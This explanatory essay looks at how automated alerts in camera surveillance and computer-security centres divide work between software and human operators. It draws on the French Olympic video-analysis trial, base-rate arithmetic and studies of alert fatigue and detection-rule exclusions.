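# How automated alerts divide decisions between software and human operators

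## What happens between an alert and a decision?

An alerting system is software that monitors more material than people could check themselves, such as camera images, faces, posts, card payments or network traffic, and sends a message, called an alert, when a case may need attention. The person who receives the alert, the operator, judges whether it is correct and then either decides what to do or passes the case to someone else. Social media platforms call this person a moderator, and banks and computer-security centres use the term analyst. Most alerts rely on a classifier, which is software that scores how likely each case is to belong to a category, such as fraud, a face on a police list or an abandoned bag.

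People make several of the important decisions before any alert exists, though the process is often described as software finding and humans deciding. Alerts about unattended bags on railway platforms are a useful example because France has documented them in detail. A French law of May 2023 let police forces and transport companies try out automated video analysis at large sporting and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympic Games. At its widest, the trial covered about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The Comité d'évaluation, the independent committee that assessed the trial, reported in early 2025.

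### How a bag becomes an alert

The French state gave bidders a list of events their software had to detect (people or vehicles in a forbidden zone, crowd movements, abnormal crowding) and others that were optional, such as abandoned objects. The companies had trained their classifiers on large numbers of short video clips, each labeled by whether it showed the event.

Staff then calibrated the software for each camera. They drew a zone on the picture, chose the events to detect inside it and set the threshold above which the software raises an alert. For crowding, the threshold is a number of people in the zone or per square metre. For a bag, it includes a length of time. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of a suitcase, which can set off an alert after one minute with nobody beside it.

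That working definition only partly matches what people mean by "abandoned". The software could not identify individuals, so it could not tell an owner from a passer-by. It might raise no alert if a traveller walked off and a stranger stopped next to the suitcase, and it might well raise one if the owner was standing close by but outside the camera's view. Much of the operator's work is judging whether a bag has actually been abandoned, which the rule alone cannot establish.

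Thresholds also determine how many alerts operators receive. Organisations in the French trial often set the crowding threshold high, for instance at more than ten people and more than five per square metre, to limit false alerts. The software then reported no crowding during the Cannes film festival. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts of that kind during the Olympics. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether the crowds were calm or the settings were strict. With face recognition, someone must also decide beforehand who goes on the watchlist, the set of faces that the software compares with passers-by.

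### From the alert to the platform

The alert gave the operator little beyond the camera, the time and the type of event. In live use, the screen did not mark which part of the image had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked such a marking, but SNCF, the national railway company, preferred its staff to analyse the image without influence from the software.

An operator first triages alerts, sorting them into those to close, those to investigate and those to act on at once. This requires someone with time to open them. During the Cannes festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts. The municipal police dealt with 25,639, and none of those required an officer on the spot. After triage, the operator verifies whether a particular alert is correct, a step French control rooms call *levée de doute*, the removal of doubt. SNCF judged objects by their contents. Luggage, opaque bin bags and gas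 cylinders might matter, but a bucket or a broom did not, since anyone could see what it held or that it held nothing.

The operator, or a supervisor, then decides whether to close the case, keep the camera on the bag, or send a patrol. The result then depends on other people arriving in time, which the Comité d'évaluation found was sometimes difficult even when the alert was good. Formal consequences were very rare. SNCF's part of the trial led to a single written offence report, on a person who had entered a tunnel closed to the public. The operator who received the alert saw the offence on the live picture and asked for a railway security team. The offence report named the operator but did not mention the algorithm, on the grounds that a human had made the observation. That reasoning is defensible, but anyone who later read only the report could not have known that software had prompted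 the operator to look.

The last step is feedback, in which an organisation uses its operators' verdicts to retrain the classifier or just to change the settings. The French trial relied on settings because the law did not provide for collecting footage to train the software. The companies did improve their training after hearing of some weaknesses, but only part of those updates reached the system used at the Games. Staff redrew zones, partly because the head and torso of someone standing on the platform can appear to be over the track in a flat image. They also adjusted the minimum interval between two alerts of the same kind from the same camera, which RATP cut to 30 seconds to avoid missing anything important. An operator who kept receiving alerts about one cleaning trolley could not pause the analysis on that camera and had to go through the system's administrators.

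Some of this work never ends. When a knock or a maintenance visit shifts a camera, its zone covers the wrong piece of floor and someone has to recalibrate it. Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, argue from case studies of supermarket self-checkouts and content moderation that such human work is a permanent part of automated systems, not a stopgap until the technology improves. The French record fits that view, at least for software that cannot adapt by itself.

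### Counting the errors

A true positive is an alert on a real case, and a false positive is an alert on something else. A false negative is a real case that the software missed, and a true negative is an ordinary scene on which it correctly raised no alert. SNCF's count of abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics covers only true and false positives.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended object present | 102 true positives | False negatives: no reliable count |
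| No unattended object present | 168 false positives | True negatives: no reliable count |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 102 out of 270, or about 38 per cent. Recall is the share of real cases that the software catches. Nobody can calculate it from SNCF's figures, because they don't include the objects the software missed. If the software had missed 34 objects, recall would have been 75 per cent; if it had missed 306, recall would have been 25 per cent, with the same precision. To measure recall, people would have to watch all the footage, or a sample of it, and compare what they saw with what the software reported. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for such sampling, but the organisations did it only occasionally. SNCF did review the incidents reported to its command post and found none that the software should have caught, but that check covers only what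 somebody had reported. The committee would also have liked staff to leave bags on purpose to test whether the software detected them.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so choosing a threshold means deciding whether false alarms or missed cases are worse. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that have the problem the alert is meant to detect.

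An alert can be technically correct and still be useless to operators. Of SNCF's 102 true positives, 81 were cleaning and maintenance equipment, which the software had flagged as its settings required. SNCF considered 21 alerts relevant, about 8 per cent of the total. The Comité d'évaluation therefore distinguished technical false positives, where the software misread the image, from operational ones, where it read the image properly but nobody needed the alert. Of the 168 technical false positives, 94 involved station furniture and 35 involved reflections, puddles or light. For the same summer, a supplier could report that 38 per cent of alerts were correct and a station manager could report that 8 per cent were relevant.

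### Four stages of automation

One way to compare systems as different as a station camera and a bank's fraud filter is by which parts of the job the software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage separately and to any degree. In the French trial, cameras acquired the information and classifiers did the first analysis, while people chose the action and carried it out. A bank that lets software decline a suspicious payment has automated all four stages for that payment. A platform may do the same for posts with very high scores, but automate only the first two stages for the rest and leave those posts to moderators.

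Verification does not fit neatly into one stage. An operator who studies the picture repeats the software's analysis. An operator with the same formal role who accepts the alert without looking properly, which researchers call automation bias, leaves the analysis to the software and in effect some of the choice of action too. Parasuraman and colleagues made a related point about design in general, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. This effect was at issue when RATP and SNCF disagreed about marking the image, since a box around the bag would save the operator time but might also end the search too early.

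### When operators chose for themselves

Control rooms in the 1990s had automated little beyond the first stage. Cameras delivered the pictures, and operators decided whom to watch. A system with 20 cameras produced about 43 million frames a day, so operators had to be selective. *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* (Norris and Armstrong, 1999) reported how they chose. Between May 1995 and April 1996, an observer shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours and recorded 888 "targeted surveillances". A surveillance counted as targeted if an operator watched someone for more than a minute, or if the police, private security or another outsider requested it.

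Operators watched 30 per cent of the people under surveillance for something related to crime, 22 per cent for disorder and 36 per cent, the largest group, for "no obvious reason". The share watched for no obvious reason was 68 per cent among black people and 35 per cent among white people, and 65 per cent among teenagers and 21 per cent among those over 30. In one case, two operators used two cameras for six minutes to watch a toy shop that four boys aged ten to twelve had entered. The boys came out slowly, with no sign of stolen goods. The operators zoomed in to look for bulges under the boys' T-shirts and found none, but one concluded that they were "definitely up to no good".

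The observer recorded "no obvious reason" when neither a person's behaviour nor a known record explained the operators' attention. Operators may sometimes have had reasons that the observer missed. But those reasons could explain the difference between black and white people only if they were far more common for one group than for the other, and the operators' own remarks about young men make a simpler explanation likely.

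This watching led to little action. In *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, Norris (1997) counted 45 deployments, in which operators got someone sent to the scene, and 12 incidents that ended in an arrest. Operators could not intervene themselves or require the police to come, and a suspicion with no concrete basis was hard to justify to an officer. One of the three sites accounted for 32 of the 45 deployments and another for three. Norris attributed this difference mainly to how closely each control room worked with the police, and less to what the cameras showed.

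Automated alerts move part of the first selection from the operator to whoever defines the alert category and sets its threshold. That can remove some of the prejudice that Norris and Armstrong recorded, since a rule about suitcases doesn't depend on who is wearing a baseball cap. It can also single people out unintentionally. In the French trial, the software sometimes raised abandoned-object alerts on people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people. Operators can still look wherever they like between alerts, so the older kind of selection continues alongside the new one.

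### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of research on alerts address different questions. To study the dispute over whether the screen should put a box around the bag, an ethnographer would sit in the control room for weeks and watch how operators read the image, when they skip a check and what they do on a busy night. This fieldwork reveals rules that no manual contains. Norris, for example, identified seven that operators used to decide who looked suspicious. *States of Surveillance* (Avis, Marciniak and Sapignoli, 2025) brings together ethnographies from several countries that compare the promises of policing technology with its daily use. However, an ethnographer sees only a few sites and usually cannot remove the box to find out what changes.

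In a design study, researchers build a version of the screen with operators and revise it as they go. They learn what information operators want and why. The version operators favour may not reduce mistakes, because people do not always work best with the tool they prefer.

An experiment can test that directly. Researchers show some participants the box and others the plain image. They already know where the bags are in the footage, so they can count misses as well as false alarms. The experiment is less realistic, though, because bags are common in a test and participants know that someone is watching them. Tests of software alone also lack realism. Before suppliers were chosen, France's national testing laboratory tried five competing products on footage that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. The Comité d'évaluation later found that results in real surroundings differed from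 those in the laboratory.

Official evaluations cover real alerts and real staff, but they depend on what the agencies choose to record. The Paris police kept no performance statistics during the Olympics, saying that their officers were not yet familiar enough with the system, and each organisation in the trial devised its own indicators. The French Sénat concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, although every organisation that had used it spoke well of it. An Assemblée nationale report on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games nonetheless discusses using the trial there, and another proposes extending the trial's safeguards to video alerts in shops.

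## Why are so many alerts false, and what does that do to the people who read them?

Most alerts are false largely because most events are innocent. When real cases are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary events produces more false alerts than there are real cases. The share of alerts that are false depends on three numbers: the base rate (*b*), or the share of events that are real cases; the detection rate (*d*), or the share of real cases that raise an alert, also called recall; and the false positive rate (*f*), or the share of ordinary events that raise an alert.

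### The arithmetic of rare cases

For an event picked at random, the chance that it is real and raises an alert is *b* × *d*. The chance that it is ordinary and raises an alert anyway is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose that software monitors 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are real. It detects 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The operator then receives 90 true alerts among 9,999 false ones, so precision is 0.9 per cent. At three minutes each, reading them all takes about 504 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts. Three minutes is a realistic figure. Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues (2014), in *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, describe a company whose analysts had that long for a first look at an alert. (A security operations centre is a team that monitors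 an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.)

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 505 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 54 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 9.5 hours |

Lowering the false positive rate raises the precision a great deal, whereas even perfect detection would barely change it. For half the alerts to be correct, *f* must fall to about *b* × *d*, which here means flagging only one ordinary event in 11,000.

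The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the first row of the table, the false positive rate is 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of the alerts are false. A supplier could truthfully call this software 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 99 per cent of events correctly, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security, using the example of a small site that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even software that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Axelsson saw no reason to expect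 the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

### Correct alerts that nobody needs

Later measurements support the arithmetic but suggest that "false" is too simple a label. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At three minutes each, reading even 24,000 would take 1,200 hours, so the team cannot have read them all. From 2020, software handled some alerts on its own, for instance by blocking the address that caused the alert.

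Only about 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack, but most of the others were not software mistakes. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks. A further 49 per cent were what security staff call benign triggers, where the software correctly recognised the pattern it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

Alerts also come in bursts, which the formula doesn't account for. In November 2021, an intruder used a hacked database server at the centre to try to log in to other machines, and those attempts alone set off more than 1,000 alerts. Analysts had many chances to notice that attack, so the share of alerts that are true doesn't reliably indicate the share of attacks a team will find.

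The term "benign trigger" comes from an interview in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers first surveyed 20 security staff, 14 of whom agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. They then interviewed 21 people in seven security centres, five of them in Britain, and coded the transcripts by theme. The 99 per cent in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who also said of the alerts that "we still have to look at them".

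Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of that 99 per cent were benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture that the interviewee thought was called a "drop table". That is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack. Another team eventually traced a surge of unusual traffic to a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone. A third was puzzled by a network that went quiet on Fridays, until someone realised that the customer had a different working week.

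SNCF's alerts about cleaning equipment in French stations were benign triggers too. The distinction between benign triggers and real mistakes may also explain an apparent contradiction in the research. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 people in security centres, who did not regard false positives as a major problem. Analysts who think of a false positive as a malfunction would not count an alert about an outdated program that their company has knowingly kept as one.

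Commercial pressure adds to the volume of alerts. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and staff there told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts passed on doubtful alerts because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. The customer then has to verify them. The study recruited people through their managers and mostly within the security industry, so it is better evidence of which kinds of false alert exist than of how common each kind is.

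### Missing what rarely appears

An operator reading the queue in the first row of the table gets one real case in every 112 alerts. People miss more targets when targets are this rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. When tools were rare, the volunteers were quicker to decide that a picture contained none.

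If operators missed true alerts at the same rate, they would overlook 27 of the 90 in the example, on top of the 10 real cases that never raised an alert. This is only an illustration, because checking a log entry differs from searching a picture.

Later experiments at first gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. That suggested people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images that resembled baggage X-rays, and volunteers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. In an earlier series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had concluded that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they answer yes, but does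 not make them see less well. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped counter this.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. This is good evidence about people who search images, such as camera operators and baggage screeners, but indirect evidence about analysts who read logs or payment records.

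### When the alarm is usually wrong

False alerts can also change whether people respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a task and interrupted them with alarms that were correct 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The others tended to answer all or none. Matching works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who skips a quarter of the alarms will, on average, skip a quarter of the real ones too.

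Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to draw on, but inferred from studies of power stations and other industrial plants that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Air traffic control is a counterexample. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths, and 45 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. However, the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly, and they had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

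A likely reason for the difference is that controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert almost at once, while the students had no independent view of the situation. Security analysts are in between, because they can check an alert but may need several minutes and access to other systems. If this is right, the damage from false alerts depends on both how many there are and how much effort each one takes to dismiss.

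### What the work is like

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and care that follows a long run of alerts that need no action. An often cited example is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that newly bought software detected the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. Many security centres switch off such functions because they don't trust the software enough to let it disrupt the business. Earlier false alerts could plausibly have made the staff in Minneapolis sceptical, but this is conjecture.

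The closest observations of daily work come from computer science students who learned fieldwork from an anthropologist and then took jobs as analysts. The largest of the three centres in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' first report had 22 analysts, working ten-hour shifts, for about 350,000 devices. One analyst read the main queue and passed a partner anything that needed more than three minutes, and the two swapped places every two hours. The centre's managers had given up an earlier product that showed only alerts above a threshold, because they wanted a human to judge each alert. They protected the queue instead by first sending new kinds of alert to a separate channel, where analysts checked whether anyone could act on them.

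By 2017, when Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues published *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, students had worked in five centres over four years. The researchers had expected urgent investigations but found boredom. Their first fieldworker burned out within a few weeks. That student handled at least 15 malware alerts a day and spent about ten minutes on each just finding out which machine was involved, who used it and when the event had happened. The team wrote a simple program that collected these facts in ten seconds. This made each alert much quicker to handle, although the alerts were no more accurate.

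The program was so easy to use that the manager told a compliance analyst to handle malware alerts as well, which was not part of the analyst's job. The researchers had to redesign the screen for someone with less technical knowledge.

Alahmadi and colleagues attribute much of the exhaustion to false alerts, but Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues put more weight on management in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015). They developed their explanation from six months of fieldwork in a corporate centre and found that it also fitted notes from a university. In their account, managers give inexperienced analysts little access and little freedom to depart from the manual, so the analysts learn little and managers see no reason to trust them with more. Managers also count closed cases to justify the centre's budget, which discourages analysts from spending long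 on any one alert. On this view, a team could still burn out even if it received far fewer false alerts.

Neither account establishes how much fatigue harms detection. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it partly by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift. The paper cites analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners as evidence that accuracy does fall.

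### Muting the alerts

Operators who can't read every alert find ways to shorten the queue. At the company with the three-minute limit, the analyst on the main queue could silence all alerts about one machine for a few hours. The partner could silence them for longer, and a senior analyst could do so permanently. A second company's software closed minor cases that nobody had picked up within seven days.

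Engineers can also add an exclusion to the detection rule, an instruction not to raise an alert in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule raised an alert when certain scheduled tasks disappeared from a Windows computer, because an attacker might have removed them. Routine upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program removed and restored the same tasks, so a maintainer added an exclusion to stop the false alerts.

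Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. One rule had gathered 27 exclusions, and maintainers removed only three, which they replaced with a differently written version.

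The two researchers identified exclusions with a program and checked a sample by hand. A single rater was able to decide 58 of the sampled cases that the program had flagged, and confirmed 48 of them. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but these errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than five to one. The maintainers' notes suggest that they often added exclusions because of false alerts. About 31 per cent of the notes on added exclusions contained words such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3 per cent of the notes on unrelated changes.

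Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule after it raises an unhelpful alert. An exclusion stops those alerts, so people are no longer prompted to reconsider it. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the timing, since 76 per cent of the exclusions that maintainers removed were removed within a year. Maintainers were also no quicker to revisit an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection for a particular method of attack, though there were only 71 such exclusions, too few to rule out a modest difference. Of those, 63 were still in force.

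Whether an exclusion is a mistake depends on the network where the rule runs, so these findings don't show that any particular one was. A public collection also differs from the private rules of a working security centre. But organisations that copy the collection inherit exclusions for programs they may never have used. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. The few hours' silence at the first company worked similarly, because the alerts came back unless someone decided otherwise.

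### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

The arithmetic partly supports this view. In the table, cutting the false positive rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent reduces the reading time from 504 hours to less than ten. Nearly half the alerts are then real. At a similar proportion, Wolfe's volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets rather than 30 per cent.

A shorter queue can also come from software that misses more real cases. Suppose engineers achieved the same false positive rate by raising the threshold, and the detection rate fell from 90 to 45 per cent. Precision would still be 31 per cent, a large improvement for the people reading the alerts, but the software would now miss 55 of the 100 real cases. Operators would see the improvement every day but would rarely learn about the missed cases.

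Better recognition does little to reduce benign triggers, which were about half of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied. Software that identified outdated programs perfectly would still report every one that a company had decided to keep, unless it had information about those decisions. Some of that information exists in lists of devices, working hours and past verdicts, and Alahmadi and colleagues recommend training models on analysts' feedback so that the models adapt to each organisation. Language models may be able to use messier records, such as emails. But when employees install a tool without telling anyone, the software may have no more information than the analysts.

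Training on past verdicts carries the same risk as an exclusion. Once a model has learned that a pattern is harmless at one company, it stops showing the pattern to people who might notice that it is no longer harmless. Whether failed attacks deserve an alert depends on the team, since some may use them to see who is probing their network while others may not have time to review them.

A filter placed after the detector cannot catch attacks that never raised an alert. Four of the 11 successful attacks in Yang and colleagues' study period were undetectable from the network alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how to write less noisy detection rules, repeats an earlier criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, applied only after a large number of poor alerts has been produced. More specific rules produce fewer poor alerts to begin with, but a rule that is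 too specific will miss variations of the same attack.

There is also little evidence from working security centres. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of software that filters, ranks or groups security alerts and found that only a few had tested it in production. Most others used public datasets or simulations, which may have a different base rate from a real network and usually lack its benign triggers. A security centre could get more relevant figures by running a new filter alongside its existing queue for a few weeks and having analysts read a sample of the alerts the filter would have removed.

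## What do camera operators know that the detector does not?

Many useless alerts in computer security come from software that recognises a pattern correctly but lacks some local fact, such as a customer's working week. Camera operators have similar local knowledge. They can often tell whose bag is on the platform, which people on the tracks work there, and whether a colleague is close enough to go and look. Engineers could give a detector some of these facts. Other judgments depend on the organisation's goals, and better image recognition would not supply them. Detailed evidence comes from a European attempt to detect abandoned luggage and the French trial at the 2024 Olympics.

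### A rule for abandoned luggage

*The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (Neyland, 2019) describes three years inside a project to build a surveillance system for an airport and a train station. The European Union funded the project on the promise of more ethical surveillance, in which operators would see less video, the system would store less, and the team would develop no new algorithms. Neyland was the project's ethnographer and was also responsible for assessing its ethics, so he writes as an insider, but he is frank about what went wrong.

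Under the luggage rule, the system issued an "abandoned luggage" alert when an object in a chosen area looked like luggage, was separate from any person, and stayed more than a set distance from people for more than a set time. To help the software find bags and people, engineers mapped the fixed features of each space, such as walls and floors, so that it could subtract them from the picture. The software then measured each remaining shape, classified it as human-shaped or luggage-shaped, and drew a box around it. The rule compared the positions of these boxes and included nothing about who owned a bag or why that person had stepped away.

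To keep the promise about seeing less, the team designed a screen without the usual bank of live video feeds. Operators would receive a text alert, click on it and watch a clip a few seconds long. The system would then store the clip if they marked it as relevant and delete it if they marked it as irrelevant.

Operators and their managers soon objected. They were used to having many pictures in front of them, ignoring most and studying the few where something seemed out of place. A clip of a lone suitcase left out the surroundings they relied on. They said that to secure the building, they needed to know who had left the suitcase, when, and where that person had gone. The same few seconds of video could show a suitcase left by a traveller buying coffee or by someone who had walked straight out of the terminal.

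The computer scientists responded with Route Reconstruction, a tool they had been developing in an earlier project. It used a database of the most common routes through the building and the average walking time between cameras. Starting from an alert, the software estimated which camera the person had probably passed earlier and when, then searched that footage for a human-shaped box of matching size. The operator accepted or rejected the several possible matches it offered, and the search continued backwards or forwards until the operator was satisfied with the route.

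This met the objection, at least in theory, but it conflicted with the project's aims. To show operators less video, the system had to record far more about how everyone moved through the building, and data protection officers on the project's ethics board asked about the amount of prior data it needed. The conflict is hard to avoid because whether a bag is abandoned depends on what its owner did before and after putting it down, and finding that out means following the owner.

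### Six hours at the airport

Before the first live demonstration to airport operators, the team ran the detector on the airport's cameras for six hours. The operators estimated that they would normally flag about six items of lost or abandoned luggage in that time. The detector flagged 2,654, roughly one every eight seconds. The operators arrived before anyone had checked the alerts, so the team had to give their manager the raw total.

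When project members later looked at a random sample of the alerts, they found that the software had flagged shiny surfaces, parts of walls, two people hugging and someone reading the departures board. The walls were an especially bad sign, because the map of fixed features was supposed to remove them. The computer scientists assumed that about 2,648 alerts were wrong by subtracting the six real items from the total of 2,654, but nobody established whether those six were among the alerts. The test therefore suggests a precision of about 0.2 per cent at best and leaves recall unknown.

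Neyland had earlier shown outside experts recordings in which the detector worked well, and now learned that the computer scientists could improve its accuracy by choosing footage from high cameras, with even lighting and no shiny floors. Crowds, sunshine and large amounts of luggage all confused the software. For the final demonstration to the funders, the team tried to find conditions in which it would work live. They chose a quiet time of day and wrapped a suitcase in yellow paper, which made little difference. Eventually they found one spot on the airport floor where the alert came reliably, and an airport employee spent two days rehearsing how to leave a bag there. After Neyland asked about transparency, the team decided to tell the funders that the event was staged. The demonstration could show that the rule worked at that spot, but a working airport is full of the conditions that the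 team had to exclude.

### Where the French operators sat

The French software raised far fewer alerts, although it made some of the same mistakes. SNCF ran object detection on 161 camera feeds during the Olympics and received 270 alerts. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official report on the trial, also describes who received the alerts. The four organisations arranged this differently, which affected how much the operators could find out.

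At SNCF, the ordinary video operators received alerts on their usual system. The software analysed at most 300 feeds at a time, but the operators could switch to any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region to see what had happened nearby. This let them do by hand some of what Route Reconstruction was meant to do automatically.

RATP put its alert operators in a separate room because it was difficult to fit more screens into the security command post. The operators checked alerts first, working in pairs if they were unsure, and contacted the command post about anything that seemed to matter. The command post then decided whether to send someone.

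The Paris police used separate consoles in their existing command rooms. Alerts arrived without a sound, so an officer had to keep watching the screen. The officer also had to enter each alert in a spreadsheet, because the law required a log. The police had trained fewer than ten operators for the Olympics and added about 20 for the Paralympics.

In Cannes, a decree allowed only municipal police officers to use the software, so one officer per shift sat in a room apart from the CCTV centre. The centre's regular operators knew the cameras and the town, but they could not take part because they were administrative staff, although the town wanted to include them. The Comité d'évaluation gave as a reason for caution that watching these screens can lead to police action and produce evidence. That is a good reason to want an accountable officer, but the rule also kept the alerts away from people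 who were well placed to interpret them.

### Correct detections of no interest

RATP's results during the Olympics show how little a technically correct alert may matter.

| Event | All alerts | Technically correct | Relevant to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| Crowding | 346 | 305 | 1 |
| Total | 2,085 | 1,569 | 14 |

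Three quarters of the alerts were technically correct, which is fairly good precision, but fewer than 1 per cent of those were worth passing to the command post. RATP attributed the difference to the large number of security and event staff already in its stations.

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical from operational false positives, and the two call for different remedies. Training on better examples can reduce technical ones, such as a puddle flagged as a bag. Reducing operational ones, such as an alert about a maintenance worker in a closed tunnel, may require a smaller zone, a timetable of maintenance work, or a decision to stop looking for that kind of event.

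Forbidden zones produced many operational false positives. In SNCF stations, the software detected people crossing the tracks, but also people who had gone into a closed area to urinate. At the Cannes film festival, everyone it detected in a forbidden zone was a security guard from the festival hall. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic water sports venue, it detected two police patrols. An operator may recognise a uniform or remember that a patrol is due, but the software flagged anyone who entered the zone.

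The software did best with events defined mainly by position, number or direction, such as someone entering a zone, standing in a dense crowd or walking the wrong way. Over 56 days at six events, 74 per cent of SNCF's alerts about forbidden zones were technically correct, compared with 33 per cent of those about abandoned objects. There were too few alerts about crowd movements to judge. The software detected fires and falls so poorly that organisations hardly used those alerts. It mistook car lights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. It also had trouble telling someone who had fallen from someone who had chosen to sit or lie down.

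Few alerts led staff to intervene. SNCF counted seven interventions, six for people in forbidden zones and one for an abandoned object. RATP reported 62, but the Comité d'évaluation describes these as cases passed to the command post, only some of which led to an intervention. The Paris police reported that 55 alerts during the Paralympics had prompted their command room to act, while the committee credited the software with one police intervention in the whole trial. The committee counted situations that needed an intervention and that staff would not have detected otherwise. Its figures are therefore a better guide to what the software added, although they exclude checks that ruled out a danger.

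The paperwork can make that contribution even harder to measure. SNCF wrote only one offence report, which named the operator but not the software. In another case, an operator who had received an alert saw someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, and the national police arrested that person further on. SNCF logged who handled each alert, so an investigator could reconstruct the software's part in such a case, but only if they already knew there had been an alert.

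### When software infers an act from a posture

Detecting violence is harder than detecting presence, because the same movement can mean different things. From October 2022 to September 2023, the London Underground tested live video analysis at Willesden Green station. According to a French interior ministry survey annexed to the Comité d'évaluation's report, the test was originally meant to catch fare dodgers, but it also covered crowd movements and criminal or antisocial behaviour. Assaults were difficult to detect, and several times a passenger set off an alert just by raising an arm. Police officers showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours to train the software to recognise them. The survey describes the test as mainly a way to refine the software, but Transport for London announced that it was extending the system to other stations.

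Cannes had similar trouble with its gun detector during the film festival. The software raised alerts on outstretched arms and on someone scratching their nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. Detection clearly improved after the town chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings. The software then recognised weapons at the Christmas market, but they were carried by soldiers protecting the event.

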